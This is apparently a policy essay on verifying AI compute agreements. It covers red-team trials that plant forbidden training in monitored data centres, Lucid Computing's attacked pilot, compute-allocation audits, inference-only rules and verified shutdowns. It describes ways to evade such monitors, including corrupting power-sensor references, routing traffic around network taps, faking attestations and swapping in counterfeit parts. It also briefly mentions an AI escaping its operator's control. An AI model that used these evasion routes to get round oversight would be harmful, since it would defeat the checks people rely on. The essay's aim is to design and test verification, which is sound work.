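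The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal, which might contain secrets. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead component, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a hoax.

Kowitt and colleagues call their work an end-to-end demonstration, meaning that it covers the path from the detector's signal to the displayed count. They acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They don't specify how a host would certify the device, or how inspectors would authenticate the detector, the power supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron source. Therefore, even if both sides can inspect a circuit part by part, the equipment around it also needs protection.

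### Deciding how much checking is enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starts its planning from the violation it needs to detect. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

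A second goal sets how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been irradiated in a reactor, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. It is three months for irradiated material, such as the plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. The agency also plans for a detection probability, the chance that its checks would reveal a diversion if one took place.

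Together, these goals determine how much work inspectors have to do. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty at least four of them to obtain 8 kilograms. If the required detection probability is 90%, inspectors have to measure 44 containers chosen at random, assuming they always recognise an empty one. If 4 kilograms were enough to matter, a state would need to empty only two, and the inspectors would have to measure 69.

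The example data centre has a threshold of 360,000 chip-hours and an accounting period of 30 days, but its Verifier would still have to add a detection probability. The nuclear figures have a firmer basis. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that inspectors can use a state's uranium stocks and enrichment facilities to estimate its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. AI has no equally mature way to calculate how often to inspect. The parties to an AI agreement would also have to keep lowering the threshold as training algorithms improved.

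### Where chips differ from warheads

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) draws on past cooperation to consider what the United States and China could verify together. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and how to do verification research that both countries would trust.

The UK–Norway exercise supports both concerns. Its inspectors could confirm only what the host had declared. An information barrier can't check for a minimum mass of plutonium if the host won't state one. An AI developer would likewise have to declare which model ran, on which chips and when, before anyone could test the claim. Norway and the UK also designed their barrier together, and each built a prototype. They said joint design was essential because both sides had to trust a device whose only output was a coloured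 light.

Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing. Experience with nuclear arms control is less useful for some of that work, because computing differs from nuclear material in ways that affect the inspection equipment.

Computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers points out, so an inspector who visits a data centre can't tell from the chips whether their past work was permitted. An inspector can measure a warhead in a sealed container again the next day, but if a network tap fails for a week, the Verifier may never recover the missing evidence. Equipment in a data centre would therefore have to work continuously, often for years, while a warhead detector might need only a few minutes per object.

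The data centre's equipment would also have to be much faster. The Apple IIe can record fewer than 20,000 radiation events a second, whereas modern network cards carry up to 800 gigabits a second. Cankaya notes that a tap needs a sophisticated processor just to turn the light in a fibre into bits. A Verifier therefore can't replace most of its equipment with parts that are easy to inspect. Cankaya's design uses such parts only to control where data can go.

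The five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues for verifying rules on data-centre computation relies on specialised hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Information barriers are far simpler, and the thirty years of work on them is a reason to doubt the estimate to the extent that it depends on both sides trusting the same electronics.

Chips have some advantages over nuclear warheads. They are commercial products, so a Verifier can buy chips of the same type, study them and destroy samples. It can also check past work by rerunning it. Testers can run real forbidden training on an isolated cluster and see whether the inspectors notice, whereas Norway and the UK had to use cobalt in place of plutonium and simulate the rest.

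## Designing and running an end-to-end test

Compute verification still lacks a measurement of how often a complete system catches an operator who is trying to cheat. Testers can get one by running real forbidden training, but the result will mean little unless the designers settle several things before installing anything, starting with the exact claim they want to test.

### From a claim to a testable breach

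Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* gives "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period" as an example of a claim. That wording is hard to test. One minute of training on one chip would make the claim false, but at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors couldn't distinguish the resulting alarm from false ones. The claim also doesn't specify which models may run, whereas Lui limits the inference-only rule to permitted models.

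For the example data centre, a testable claim would be that the building's chips spent less than 360,000 chip-hours over these 30 days on anything except inference from approved models. This limit should be based on the purpose of the rule. Clymer's 95% threshold in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* depends on how much compute a developer could hide elsewhere, so lowering that estimate would require a new test at a stricter threshold.

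A test's boundary determines which violations its result covers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster, states its own boundary unusually clearly. It leaves others to decide which workloads to allow and whether the declared ones comply, and it excludes undeclared compute. Those limits are reasonable for one component, but a test of the whole system has to cover more, including the people who judge the evidence. In the example, the designers might set the boundary at the building's walls. The test would then cover unlisted chips inside, but even a perfect score would provide no evidence about a second site.

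The threat model has to match what the testers can do. Suppose the designers choose as the adversary a company that is cheating without its government's help and has the resources of RAND's level OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Ten testers with six months and the same budget can imitate that adversary fairly well if they have the operator's full access to the building. They can't imitate a state with 1,000 experts, so their results shouldn't be cited as evidence of how the system would perform against one.

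Next, the designers list everything the system takes for granted, with the evidence for each item. For the example, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | How testers could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip list is complete | A physical count that matches suppliers' records | Bring unlisted chips into the building |
| All outside traffic crosses a tap | Inspection of the cables during construction | Look for a second route out |
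| The reference recording contains only permitted work | Inspectors watched the recording and reran the work | Run training while inspectors record |
| The chips are no faster than declared | The Verifier's own speed measurements | Understate the speed and use the spare time |
| The operator can't predict which records inspectors will choose | A check on who makes the random choices and who can see them | Try to learn the choices in advance |

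Some assumptions on the list will have no supporting evidence. That is acceptable if the final report repeats them, because the result holds only if they are true. Good design can also change the list. For example, the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* removes chips but adds guards and cameras, so the testers would need permission to try to deceive the guards.

### Installing the system and keeping it running

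The system should be tested in a data centre that is serving real customers, because ordinary work causes many failures. Technicians replace broken parts at night, and a surge in demand can change the traffic within minutes. The testers should start on the first day of installation and work as if they were the operator's staff, because an operator can lay a second cable much more easily before the taps go in than later, under the Verifier's cameras.

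Engineers can practise some of this without any AI chips. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* advertises a test cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, free to qualified researchers who commit to publishing their results. Lucid offers real cable paths, access controls and maintenance windows (set periods when technicians may work on the equipment), but doesn't guarantee GPUs.

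Repairs use up part of the allowance for unverified time. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips has its own current sensor, each sensor fails about once a year, and a replacement takes three days. About 833 sensors would fail each month, leaving about 60,000 chip-hours without power readings. That is a sixth of the amount that would count as a consequential breach. A dishonest operator may also be able to choose which sensors fail. The test must therefore include breakdowns, some caused by the testers, and record what inspectors do while a device is out of action.

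Updates can also invalidate a good test result. New serving software may change the current the chips draw, so inspectors have to record the reference again, and Kimpson found that training hidden in a reference can blind the monitor without raising an alarm. Testers should therefore try to corrupt the new reference as well as the original. They should also try to pass off a counterfeit part as a spare, or an altered program as a routine update to the Verifier's equipment. These attacks require access to the supply of parts or to the keys that approve updates. They test the assumption that replacements are genuine. If one succeeded, the operator could dictate the readings that inspectors rely on.

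### Finding attacks, then measuring detection

Builders tend to test their systems against the attacks they designed for, so someone else should choose the attacks. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton argues that early development should happen in public, but that red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) requires the cybersecurity experience of a nation state. Milton, who runs Amodo and admits to promoting its interests, suggests that the UK's AISI try to disguise workloads in the pilot Amodo is building. Outside testers would be valuable because the field is so small. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work on it full time, so a tester from within the field may well know the people who made the device.

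The testers first search for attacks that work. They can read the design, practise on a replica and follow up anything promising. This produces a list of weaknesses but no detection rate, because the number of successful attacks depends on how long the testers keep looking. The builders repair what they can, and then everyone agrees to freeze the design.

In the measured trial that follows, the testers use their best attacks to plant violations, actually running forbidden work in consequential amounts at times unknown to the verification system's operators. They can train a harmless model, as long as its training uses the chips in the same way as forbidden training would. A random draw decides which days contain a violation, because the operators would look harder on a day when they expected one. A referee outside both teams keeps the schedule and publishes its hash beforehand, so that nobody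 can rewrite the schedule to fit the results.

### Why 59 planted violations, and what they leave out

Suppose the designers want to show with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 95% of violations. If the true detection probability were exactly 95%, the chance of catching *n* independent violations in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. It first falls below 5% at 59:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1%, and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

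So 59 planted violations with no misses are enough. A system with a lower detection probability would be even less likely to catch all 59. The same reasoning gave the bound on the miss rate of Kimpson's power sensor.

Even a system that catches 99% of violations would fail this standard about 45% of the time, by missing at least one of the 59. Designers can allow for one miss by planting 93 violations, or for two by planting 124, but they have to choose how many misses to allow before the trial begins. If the builders could quietly start again after each failure, a system that catches exactly 95% of violations would have a 39% chance of passing within ten attempts. Builders who repair the system can start a new count, because the earlier results came from a different system, but the published report has to include the failed rounds.

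The trials must also be independent. Running the same attack 59 times in one afternoon, with the same software and inspectors, provides evidence closer to that of one trial than of 59 independent trials.

Even 59 sound trials cover only the kinds of violation that the testers planted. Suppose all 59 hid training among inference requests and the system caught every one. An operator with access to the cabling might still escape detection every time by sending the results out by a route that bypasses the taps, breaking the assumption that all traffic crosses them. Planting 5,900 violations of the original kind would give a more precise detection rate for that kind, but it wouldn't test the bypass.

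Spreading the trials across several attacks weakens the evidence about each. If 60 violations are divided equally among four attacks, each attack is tried 15 times, and catching all 15 shows only that its detection rate is above about 82%. Since a cheater will choose the attack least likely to be detected, each attack needs its own 59 trials, or 236 in all.

### From an alarm to a verdict

A planted violation counts as detected only if the process ends in a finding of breach before an agreed deadline. Suppose the sensors raise an alarm for all 59 violations, but in nine cases the investigators accept the operator's story about a faulty power supply. The system has then detected only 50 of the 59, or about 85%. Testers should therefore keep playing the operator during the investigation, with plausible excuses, slow replies and missing files. The investigators should be the people who would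 do the job in practice, because the system's designers would probably catch more violations than they would.

### What the published report must contain

The main result is the probability of detecting the consequential violation. The report should give this probability separately for each attack, with the number of trials and the confidence limit.

Testers should measure time to detection from the start of the forbidden work to the verdict. Kimpson's median of three seconds is only the delay before an alarm on one chip. An operator who used all 10,000 chips could complete a consequential breach in 36 hours, so a verdict that took two weeks could establish guilt but would come too late to stop the training.

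A test should report how many false alarms inspectors have to investigate each day, which determines how many inspectors the site needs. It should also report how often a period in which the site complied ends in a wrongful finding of breach.

The operator will also want to know how much information the Verifier could obtain. A separate group of testers can play a dishonest Verifier and try to extract a marked secret, such as a string of random numbers stored with the model's weights, through the monitoring equipment. The test report would state how much information left in the agreed messages and how much more the testers extracted. According to Milton, the UK staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information.

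Costs include equipment, inspectors' time and any slowdown in customers' work. Slowing the example data centre by 3% would be like losing 300 chips.

The report should list the attacks that the testers considered but did not try, and explain whether they lacked time, money or legal permission. It should also give the date when the result expires and the changes that could invalidate it sooner, such as a new type of chip, a firmware update, a much larger site or a newly published attack.

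### A one-page plan for the example data centre

Planting 59 full-size violations in the example would use 21.2 million chip-hours, nearly three months of the site's entire capacity. With one violation in each monthly accounting period, the trial would last almost five years. The plan below therefore treats each group of 500 chips as a hall with its own daily accounts. A hall has 12,000 chip-hours a day, so a 5% violation uses 600. The figures are illustrative.

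| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a given day, a hall spent less than 600 chip-hours on anything except inference from approved models |
| Boundary | Four halls with 2,000 listed chips, plus any unlisted chips inside them; every step from inventory to verdict. Other sites are out of scope |
| Adversary | A company acting without its government, with ten specialists, six months, $1 million and full access to the building. It cheats only if it expects to escape detection |
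| Assumptions | Those listed above, and that results for one hall on one day carry over to the whole site |
| Installation | Two months, in halls that are serving customers. Testers are present from the first day |
| Search | Six months. Testers choose the attacks without the builders' review and include repairs and updates. Builders fix the weaknesses, then freeze the design |
| Measured trial | Ninety days in four halls, or 360 hall-days. A random draw assigns 177 to violations, 59 for each of the testers' three best attacks, and leaves 183 clean |
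| Secrecy | An outside referee holds the schedule and publishes its hash. Inspectors know neither the dates nor the number of violations |
| Verdict | Inspectors have seven days to decide on each hall-day. An undecided case counts as a miss if it contained a violation |
| Pass | No missed violation, no wrongful finding of breach, no marked secret outside the building, and a slowdown below 3% |
| After a failure | Builders repair the system, and the referee draws a new schedule |
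| Publication | All rounds within three months, pass or fail. Attack details that would help a cheat can wait for a repair |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the chips, firmware, serving software or detection software change |

The 177 violations would use about 106,000 chip-hours, less than a third of one full-size breach. Using daily accounts is partly justified because a breach that takes 5% of the whole site's month must take at least 5% of some hall's day. A system that reliably detects the daily breach therefore has at least one chance to catch the monthly one. But inspectors at the full site would watch 20 halls instead of four, and the trial can't show how well they would cope. Inspectors would also be more alert during the trial, with violations on half of all hall-days, than in a quiet year.

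To pass, a system must catch all 177 attacks. If it had a 99% chance of catching each one, it would have only a 17% chance of passing, so its builders would want to catch more than 99% in rehearsal.

Wrongful findings are much harder to rule out. If none occurred on 183 clean hall-days, the rate could still be as high as 1.6% per hall-day. At that rate the full site, with 600 hall-days a month, could face about ten wrongful findings a month. To show with the same confidence that an honest site would face fewer than one a year, all 20 halls would have to run for about three years without a wrongful finding.

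### Lucid Computing's testbed

In 2026, Lucid Computing began a project of this kind inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. The intended result, which Lucid calls an attacked pilot, is a complete system that engineers install on working hardware and independent testers try to defeat. The first version uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. It covers three claims: where the computing takes place, how the operator uses it, and which model the chips have loaded.

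In each server, a control board that starts before the main processor checks the firmware, establishes the server's identity and signs power readings. TEEs attest to the software and the model, while a programmable network card restricts and measures traffic. A separate computer in the cluster, the Assurance Node, compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so a missing receipt would be noticeable. The system never keeps full copies of the traffic, which protects customers' data but means inspectors can't pick an old request and rerun it, as they could in Cankaya's design. Lucid plans to develop separate prototypes for recomputation.

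Lucid Computing builds and repairs the system, but the host institute decides how to attack it. Lucid does not review the plan in advance. Before testing begins, the parties agree to publish the results whatever the outcome. The institute runs the cluster, which should give its testers much the same access as a real Prover would have. Lucid chose the three claims, although it invites others to challenge them.

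The planned attacks cover much of the evidence chain. Replacing a server's firmware requires physical access to its circuit board and tests the assumption that the server starts with approved code. If the attack worked, later reports from that server could be false. Faking an attestation tests whether a signed report comes from the stated chip and software. It might require control of the server or a stolen key, and could let an unapproved model pass as an approved one. Falsifying power readings requires access to the sensor or its data, and could hide undeclared work because the readings are assumed to show the chips' true consumption. With control of the network equipment, testers could look for routes around the monitored card, which is supposed to handle all the traffic. They will also try flooding the system with more data than it can process, which may require only a network connection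 and could leave gaps in the record. They will look for side channels as well, which are unintended signals that someone nearby might use to extract secrets.

Lucid's first acceptance target is to estimate computing from power readings to within 10% of H100 benchmarks. The system must also detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs and any network traffic above approved limits. Lucid must fix all High or Critical software flaws found in the test.

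These targets would not be enough for the example data centre, where a 10% error is 720,000 chip-hours, twice a consequential breach. Random errors on different chips would partly cancel out, but the operator may be able to choose work that produces an error common to all of them, which would not. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used by an operation on an A100 could vary by a factor of two, so accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee accuracy when an operator is cheating. The two detection targets also lack a number of trials, a required probability and a limit on false alarms.

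A cluster this small limits what the testers can try. One chip is 6.25% of a 16-chip cluster, so to divert exactly 5%, they would have to hide the work in part of a chip's time instead of taking whole chips for the whole period. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current confidential computing, the commercial use of TEEs, is typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The testbed's GPUs have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little for such a model.

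Lucid acknowledges most of these limits and says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It notes that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips remains unsolved. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the path of the traffic and assurance that installers have fitted them properly. The system can't verify undeclared chips, and it limits side channels but doesn't eliminate them.

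Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in a good result because it sells this kind of technology. Its *Independent Attestation Verification* describes the company's AI Passport, which lets users download signed evidence about a machine and check it against the chip maker's certificates. Outside testers and the publication rule reduce this conflict of interest, provided the negative results are published. Lucid has set aside 18 months for the work. If Lucid or the institute had published any results by early December 2026, they were not easy to find.

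### Where the field stands

Lucid explains its choice of project by pointing to Amodo's Verification SitRep, which tracks progress on the technology needed for recomputation. By Lucid Computing's account, the component algorithms have made significant progress, but most of what would turn them into a working system has not:

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Component algorithms | Significant progress |
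| Security of recomputation servers | Not on track |
| Reporting of verification results | Not on track |
| Assurance that taps are properly installed | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started |

The weak grades are for work that a laboratory can't easily do alone, because it needs a real building, an operator willing to host the equipment, and skilled attackers. Low funding is probably part of the reason too. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification aimed at international coordination, and perhaps as little as £5 million. IFP, a US think tank, proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes.

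### From the bench to full deployment

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-step readiness scale, from basic principles to proven use. That scale can be misleading for verification, because a power sensor that has worked in data centres for years would score highly even if nobody had ever tried to fool it. Amodo instead describes progress as an increase in both precision and robustness. The stages below therefore separate tests with an honest operator from tests with an attacker.

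| Stage | What happens | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Outsiders look for flaws on paper | These reviewers found no fatal flaw |
| Bench test | One mechanism runs on a few chips under known conditions | The mechanism does its own job under those conditions |
| Attacked bench test | Testers adapt their disguises to the mechanism | The mechanism resists these attacks to the measured degree |
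| Integrated pilot | The whole system runs at a working site with an honest operator | The parts work together, at a known cost and false-alarm rate |
| Attacked pilot | Independent testers attack the whole system and plant violations | At this size, the system catches these violations with at least a stated probability |
| Deployment at scale | Large sites use the system for years, with occasional planted violations | Detection holds up at full size, through repairs and updates |

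Cankaya's draft is at the design review stage. Kimpson's experiment was a bench test with fixed disguises, while Rahman and Tajdari let their evader adapt. Amodo is working towards an integrated pilot on a rack of H200s, using network taps and DiFR, the statistical method for checking recorded answers. Lucid's project would be the first of these to run a pilot under attack, a stage Lucid itself calls only one rung on the ladder. If the system withstands the attacks, the company wants to develop it into a reference design. Before rival states could use it, both governments would also have to believe the results. Milton proposes international verification experiments for 2027.

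Moving from an attacked pilot to deployment is a large step because a larger site is more likely to contain rare faults. Suppose installers make a serious mistake on one server in 1,000. A pilot with two servers would almost certainly not reveal it. At eight chips per server, the example data centre has 1,250 servers and would probably contain at least one faulty server, while a site with 100,000 chips would have about 12. An operator who found those servers before the verifier did could run the forbidden work on them.

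Tests with planted violations therefore have to continue after deployment. At one planted violation a month, a single site would take nearly five years to reach 59, but a Verifier with 20 similar sites could complete a new set of 59 every three months.

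## When partly tested verification is still worth using

No complete verification system is known to have withstood independent attackers, and a government that wants to slow AI development in 2027 may have to act before one does. It could use the existing tools, or switch the chips off until better tools are available. The right choice depends on who might cheat and on what the Verifier intends to do with a report that finds no violations.

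### The case for starting now

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that rules for American companies could take effect with almost no preparation. The group thinks preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective, but it would not delay the rules to prepare. It suggests that whistleblower protections and interviews might be sufficient to check how a company divides its compute if penalties were harsh enough, though it would still prefer auditors with roughly the access of a trusted employee.

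This argument assumes that a company is easier to deter than a state. Under the deterrence condition, *d* × *L* > *G*, a check that caught 30% of violations would deter a company that stood to lose four times what it could gain by cheating, but not a state that expected to lose only twice what it gained.

Supporters also expect early use to expose faults while they are still easy to fix. Dean and Larsen argue that later regulation will be faster to write and more workable if companies have already built and stress-tested a reporting process. They also expect public reports to prompt a lot of checking inside the companies, because chief executives and boards will want to avoid publishing something false.

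Waiting also has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology for one proposed US-China deal is one to two years away. Its author has recommended grants to organisations developing that technology, so this is a supporter's estimate. If engineers began only after the two governments agreed to a deal, the governments would have to manage without the technology for that long. They might also never agree, since, as Harack and colleagues point out, the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check it. IFP therefore recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that cooperation remains an option.

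### The case for restraint

If someone evades a check successfully, the result looks the same as compliance. For example, Kimpson's power monitor could fail to flag hidden training once its reference recording was corrupt.

Even a weak check that nobody has fooled justifies only a little extra confidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is cheating, and the check catches 30% of cheats and never accuses an honest company. After a clean report, the chance that the company is cheating is

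(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

A fall from 20% to 15% is worth having, so a weak check is better than none. But it can easily do harm if it replaces a better one. If the regulator took the clean report as proof and cancelled inspections that would have caught 40% of cheats, the new check would have made cheaters less likely to be caught.

Cheating may also move to places that nobody is watching. A company that has to limit its own research could have an outside firm generate training data or run practice tasks for its models, and then use the results. AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data for this reason. To enforce the ban, auditors would have to check the company's purchases as well as its data centres.

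A poor design may also become hard to remove once it is in law. AI Futures Project raises this concern about its own idea of having outside experts estimate the risk from each company and the government set a maximum. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a poor version of the scheme could crowd out approaches that are harder to game. A law that named a particular sensor or log format could have a similar effect, because companies would buy equipment and train staff for it, then resist replacing it after somebody found a way around it. A legislature can reduce this danger by specifying what companies have to demonstrate, letting them choose the device, and making approvals expire.

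These objections matter most when a lot depends on the result. For example, location checks on exported chips can be useful despite their flaws because a suspicious reply only starts an investigation. AI Futures Project applies similar caution to a proposed requirement that companies use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the work. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that the outcome would be tolerable even if all of that compute effectively went into making models more capable. It would rise towards 25% only if the arrangement seemed to be working. When a check has an unknown error rate, it is sensible to use it first where its complete failure would be tolerable.

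### Compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed proposal for early use is verified compute allocation disclosures, which AI Futures Project put forward in November 2026. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland believes with medium confidence that nearly all plans for slowing AI need something like this, except those that switch the chips off. For instance, a rule might make companies wait several months before using a new model internally. The rule wouldn't mention compute, but an auditor could enforce it only by knowing that no hidden chips were running the model.

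In the procedure Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log every job on its chips as research and development, inference for customers, inference for internal use, or monitoring. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the user or owner responsible. A research entry also includes the code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs it started. An inference entry identifies the model and counts the tokens. It includes a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data, and notes whether the text later goes into training.

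The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent time on an H100, and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. AI software would do some of the sorting, and people would do the rest. Capabilities work includes data preparation, experiments on algorithms, the training of stronger models, and internal inference that supports any of these. It also includes safety research that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and has many borderline cases. The company counts spare chips, downtime and racks that have not entered service separately as idle compute.

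In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. They add the 2% that serves customers whose text the company later trains on, for a total of 66%.

The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as something other than capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 5% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the chance of drawing at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. A reader would still have to recognise the misclassification from the company's own description.

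Lifland says the auditor has to establish both that the compute it can see follows the reported allocation and that the company isn't using any other compute. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and misclassified research, because companies can drift into both without anyone explicitly lying. They also allow for executives who do lie, and for employees who conspire without the executives' knowledge. To deter lying, they would first put the reports into the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California AI law, and later into financial disclosures, which carry real liability.

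Dean and Larsen consider this baseline too weak for a slowdown. They estimate that an error of about 6% would remain after extra auditing. They based that estimate on reasoning about possible attacks, not on an audit of a company that was trying to deceive them.

If the 6% error means six percentage points of a company's total compute, it would be small enough for some purposes. A company that reported cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20% might be using 26%, but it would still have made a large cut. The same error would be a bigger problem under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen consider, because a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. To be sure of compliance, a regulator would have to require a reported figure of 9% or less.

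They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and are not very confident in any particular detail.

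*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more sceptical of totals. It expects that checking only the split between training and inference would not be enough against covert AI development, and calls for evidence of individual jobs that nobody can alter later. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of adversary, since that paper's design is meant for rival states. Dean and Larsen's auditors would also see records of individual jobs, though the public would see only totals. But the company writes those records, so a rival state would have little reason to believe them without its own taps or sensors.

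### The dispute over checking only inference

Another way to start early is to permit only inference, which makes the rule easier to check. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Lui reports that Plan A's verification would begin with inference alone and add verified training later, and sees growing interest in this order among people who work on compute verification.

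Supporters of limiting compute to inference see it as the quickest route to a halt in training that other countries can check. Inspectors could rely on recomputation and bandwidth limits. They wouldn't have to decide whether a training run is too large or its purpose acceptable, because any training would be a breach. Companies could also keep earning money from their existing models. AI Futures Project's simplest domestic option would similarly require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle.

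In a December 2026 post, Lui warns against staking all or most of the field's technical and political effort on inference-only verification. Lui does not call it useless, suggest that people stop working on it, or propose going straight to training verification.

This caution is reasonable because AI models can do research by running experiments, writing code and proposing better algorithms. Much of this work on the monitored chips is inference, so an approved model might spend the month designing its successor without breaking the rule. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing software research would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump once training resumed. Thieves might also steal the improvements before then. Requiring companies to serve only outside customers would help, but a customer could do the research and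 pass the results back. AI Futures Project adds that companies might generate large amounts of training data in advance, and that engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

A complete halt also stops training that many people would want to continue. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests allowing training that makes models harder to misuse and narrow scientific work in areas such as medicine. An inference-only system can't distinguish this training from the forbidden kind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the work on checking training runs to take about three years. If that work began only after a halt, governments might have to choose between keeping the halt in place until it was finished and allowing training they couldn't verify.

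Plan A also includes verified training, and Lui supports continued work on inference, so the two sides differ over how to divide the effort. More of the components needed for inference-only checks already work, including exact recomputation and practical proofs for short requests, so it is reasonable to deploy those checks first. But training verification will probably take longer, which is a reason to start work on it now instead of waiting until the inference checks are finished.

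### Switching off, and switching on again

If neither kind of check is ready when governments agree to stop training, they can fall back on a shutdown monitored by inspectors and satellites until technical verification allows a restart. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty signed today would probably require such a shutdown, and thinks that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and more likely.

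Confirming that a data centre is switched off is much easier than confirming what it computes. At about 700 watts per chip, the 10,000 chips in the example data centre would draw 7 megawatts at full load. An operator who secretly ran 500 of them would need 350 kilowatts. That could go unnoticed in a working data centre, but it would be obvious on a power meter in a building that should be using almost no power.

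The meter on the grid connection isn't enough, though, because data centres have other sources of power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Inspectors would therefore also have to check the generators and batteries, or remove parts the chips can't run without.

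Colgan and colleagues also found that American officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly in an emergency where an AI system had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and the grid would be a weak backstop at best. The paper concludes that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A treaty would leave more time to prepare than an emergency, but governments would have to use that time to pass the necessary laws. They would need the same powers again if a verification system failed after the restart and the chips had to be shut off again.

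A shutdown also doesn't stop undeclared chips. *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. Switching off those sites would leave up to 1.5% of the chips to be found by other means.

AI Frontiers argues that governments could slow AI without shutting everything down or waiting for new technology. Under its proposal, called whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs, and could question employees and use AI to search the records for violations. To find hidden projects, the two countries would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the declared chips, and also check satellite images and electricity data. The arrangement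 would give them years to develop better tools.

The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, since each side would show its rival nearly everything. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these secrets through hacking, bribery and ordinary staff turnover. That may be true of many research ideas, but a government that believed it was ahead would still give up whatever its rival had not yet stolen. Inspectors would also be reading the companies' own records, which a determined state could falsify. Doing so would require many employees to keep their false accounts consistent for years while foreign inspectors were present. So the method may be strong, but AI Frontiers presents no trial in which inspectors tried to catch a company deceiving them.

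A restart can also happen in stages. Running all 500 chips in one hall of the example data centre for 30 days takes 360,000 chip-hours, exactly the threshold for a consequential breach. The operator could therefore run slightly less than one hall before the monitoring system had been shown to be reliable, because even if all of those hours went to forbidden training, the total would stay below the threshold. Running more halls would mean relying on the system, and inspectors could allow more as it withstood attacks. With many such data centres, the parties would have to apply the limit to their combined use, or small amounts at each site could add up to a large training run.

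### Matching the evidence to the use

The table gives the least evidence that would justify each use, on the scale that runs from design review to deployment.

| Use | Least evidence | What a clean result could justify | Published positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Design review | Building the mechanism and letting testers attack it | Little disagreement |
| Voluntary disclosure | A bench test of any sensor, and an outside audit of the company's logs | Believing that a large change in compute use took place | Dean and Larsen would begin with logs and an auditor |
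| Domestic audit | An integrated pilot, plus attacked bench tests of any device the company can reach | Fewer follow-up inspections, but not their removal | AI Futures Project would begin with almost no preparation |
| Treaty between rivals, chips off | Practice inspections that include backup power | Believing that declared sites are idle | David (in Somerville) thinks this is probably all that is possible today |
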